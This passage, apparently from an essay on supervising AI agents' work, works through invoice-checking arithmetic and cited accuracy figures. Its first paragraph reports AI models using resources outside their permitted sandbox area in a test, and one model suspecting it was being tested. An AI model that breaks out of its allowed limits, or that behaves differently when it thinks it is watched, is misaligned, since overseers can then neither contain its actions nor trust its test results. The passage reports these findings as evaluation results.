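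Agents also seem to be getting better at staying within the limits set for them. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened environment, where most tasks were impossible to complete without breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used something outside its permitted area in 39% of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to suspect it was being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

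Consistency is harder to judge because companies report it less often. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The model got the other 37.5% wrong at least once, so an analyst who asked it only once would still need to check the answer.

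In the invoice example, if the agent's accuracy rose from 95% to 99%, the clerk could check half as many invoices and leave about as many errors as before. Only ten of the 1,000 invoices would be wrong, and the same checks would leave one error. Checking a random half would leave five or six. If the company dropped the checks altogether, all ten errors would get through, twice as many as when the clerk checked the less accurate agent's work. To have only five errors without checks, the company would need an agent that is right 99.5% of the time.

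The remaining errors may also be harder to find. Mollick writes that Fable 5.2's weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. If the clerk caught only half of the 99% agent's errors, five would get through, the same number as when the agent was 95% accurate and she caught nine in ten.

Companies can avoid much of this uncertainty by reducing supervision one task at a time, as Epoch AI has done with basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues removed the task from their test, and Epoch now partly automates it.
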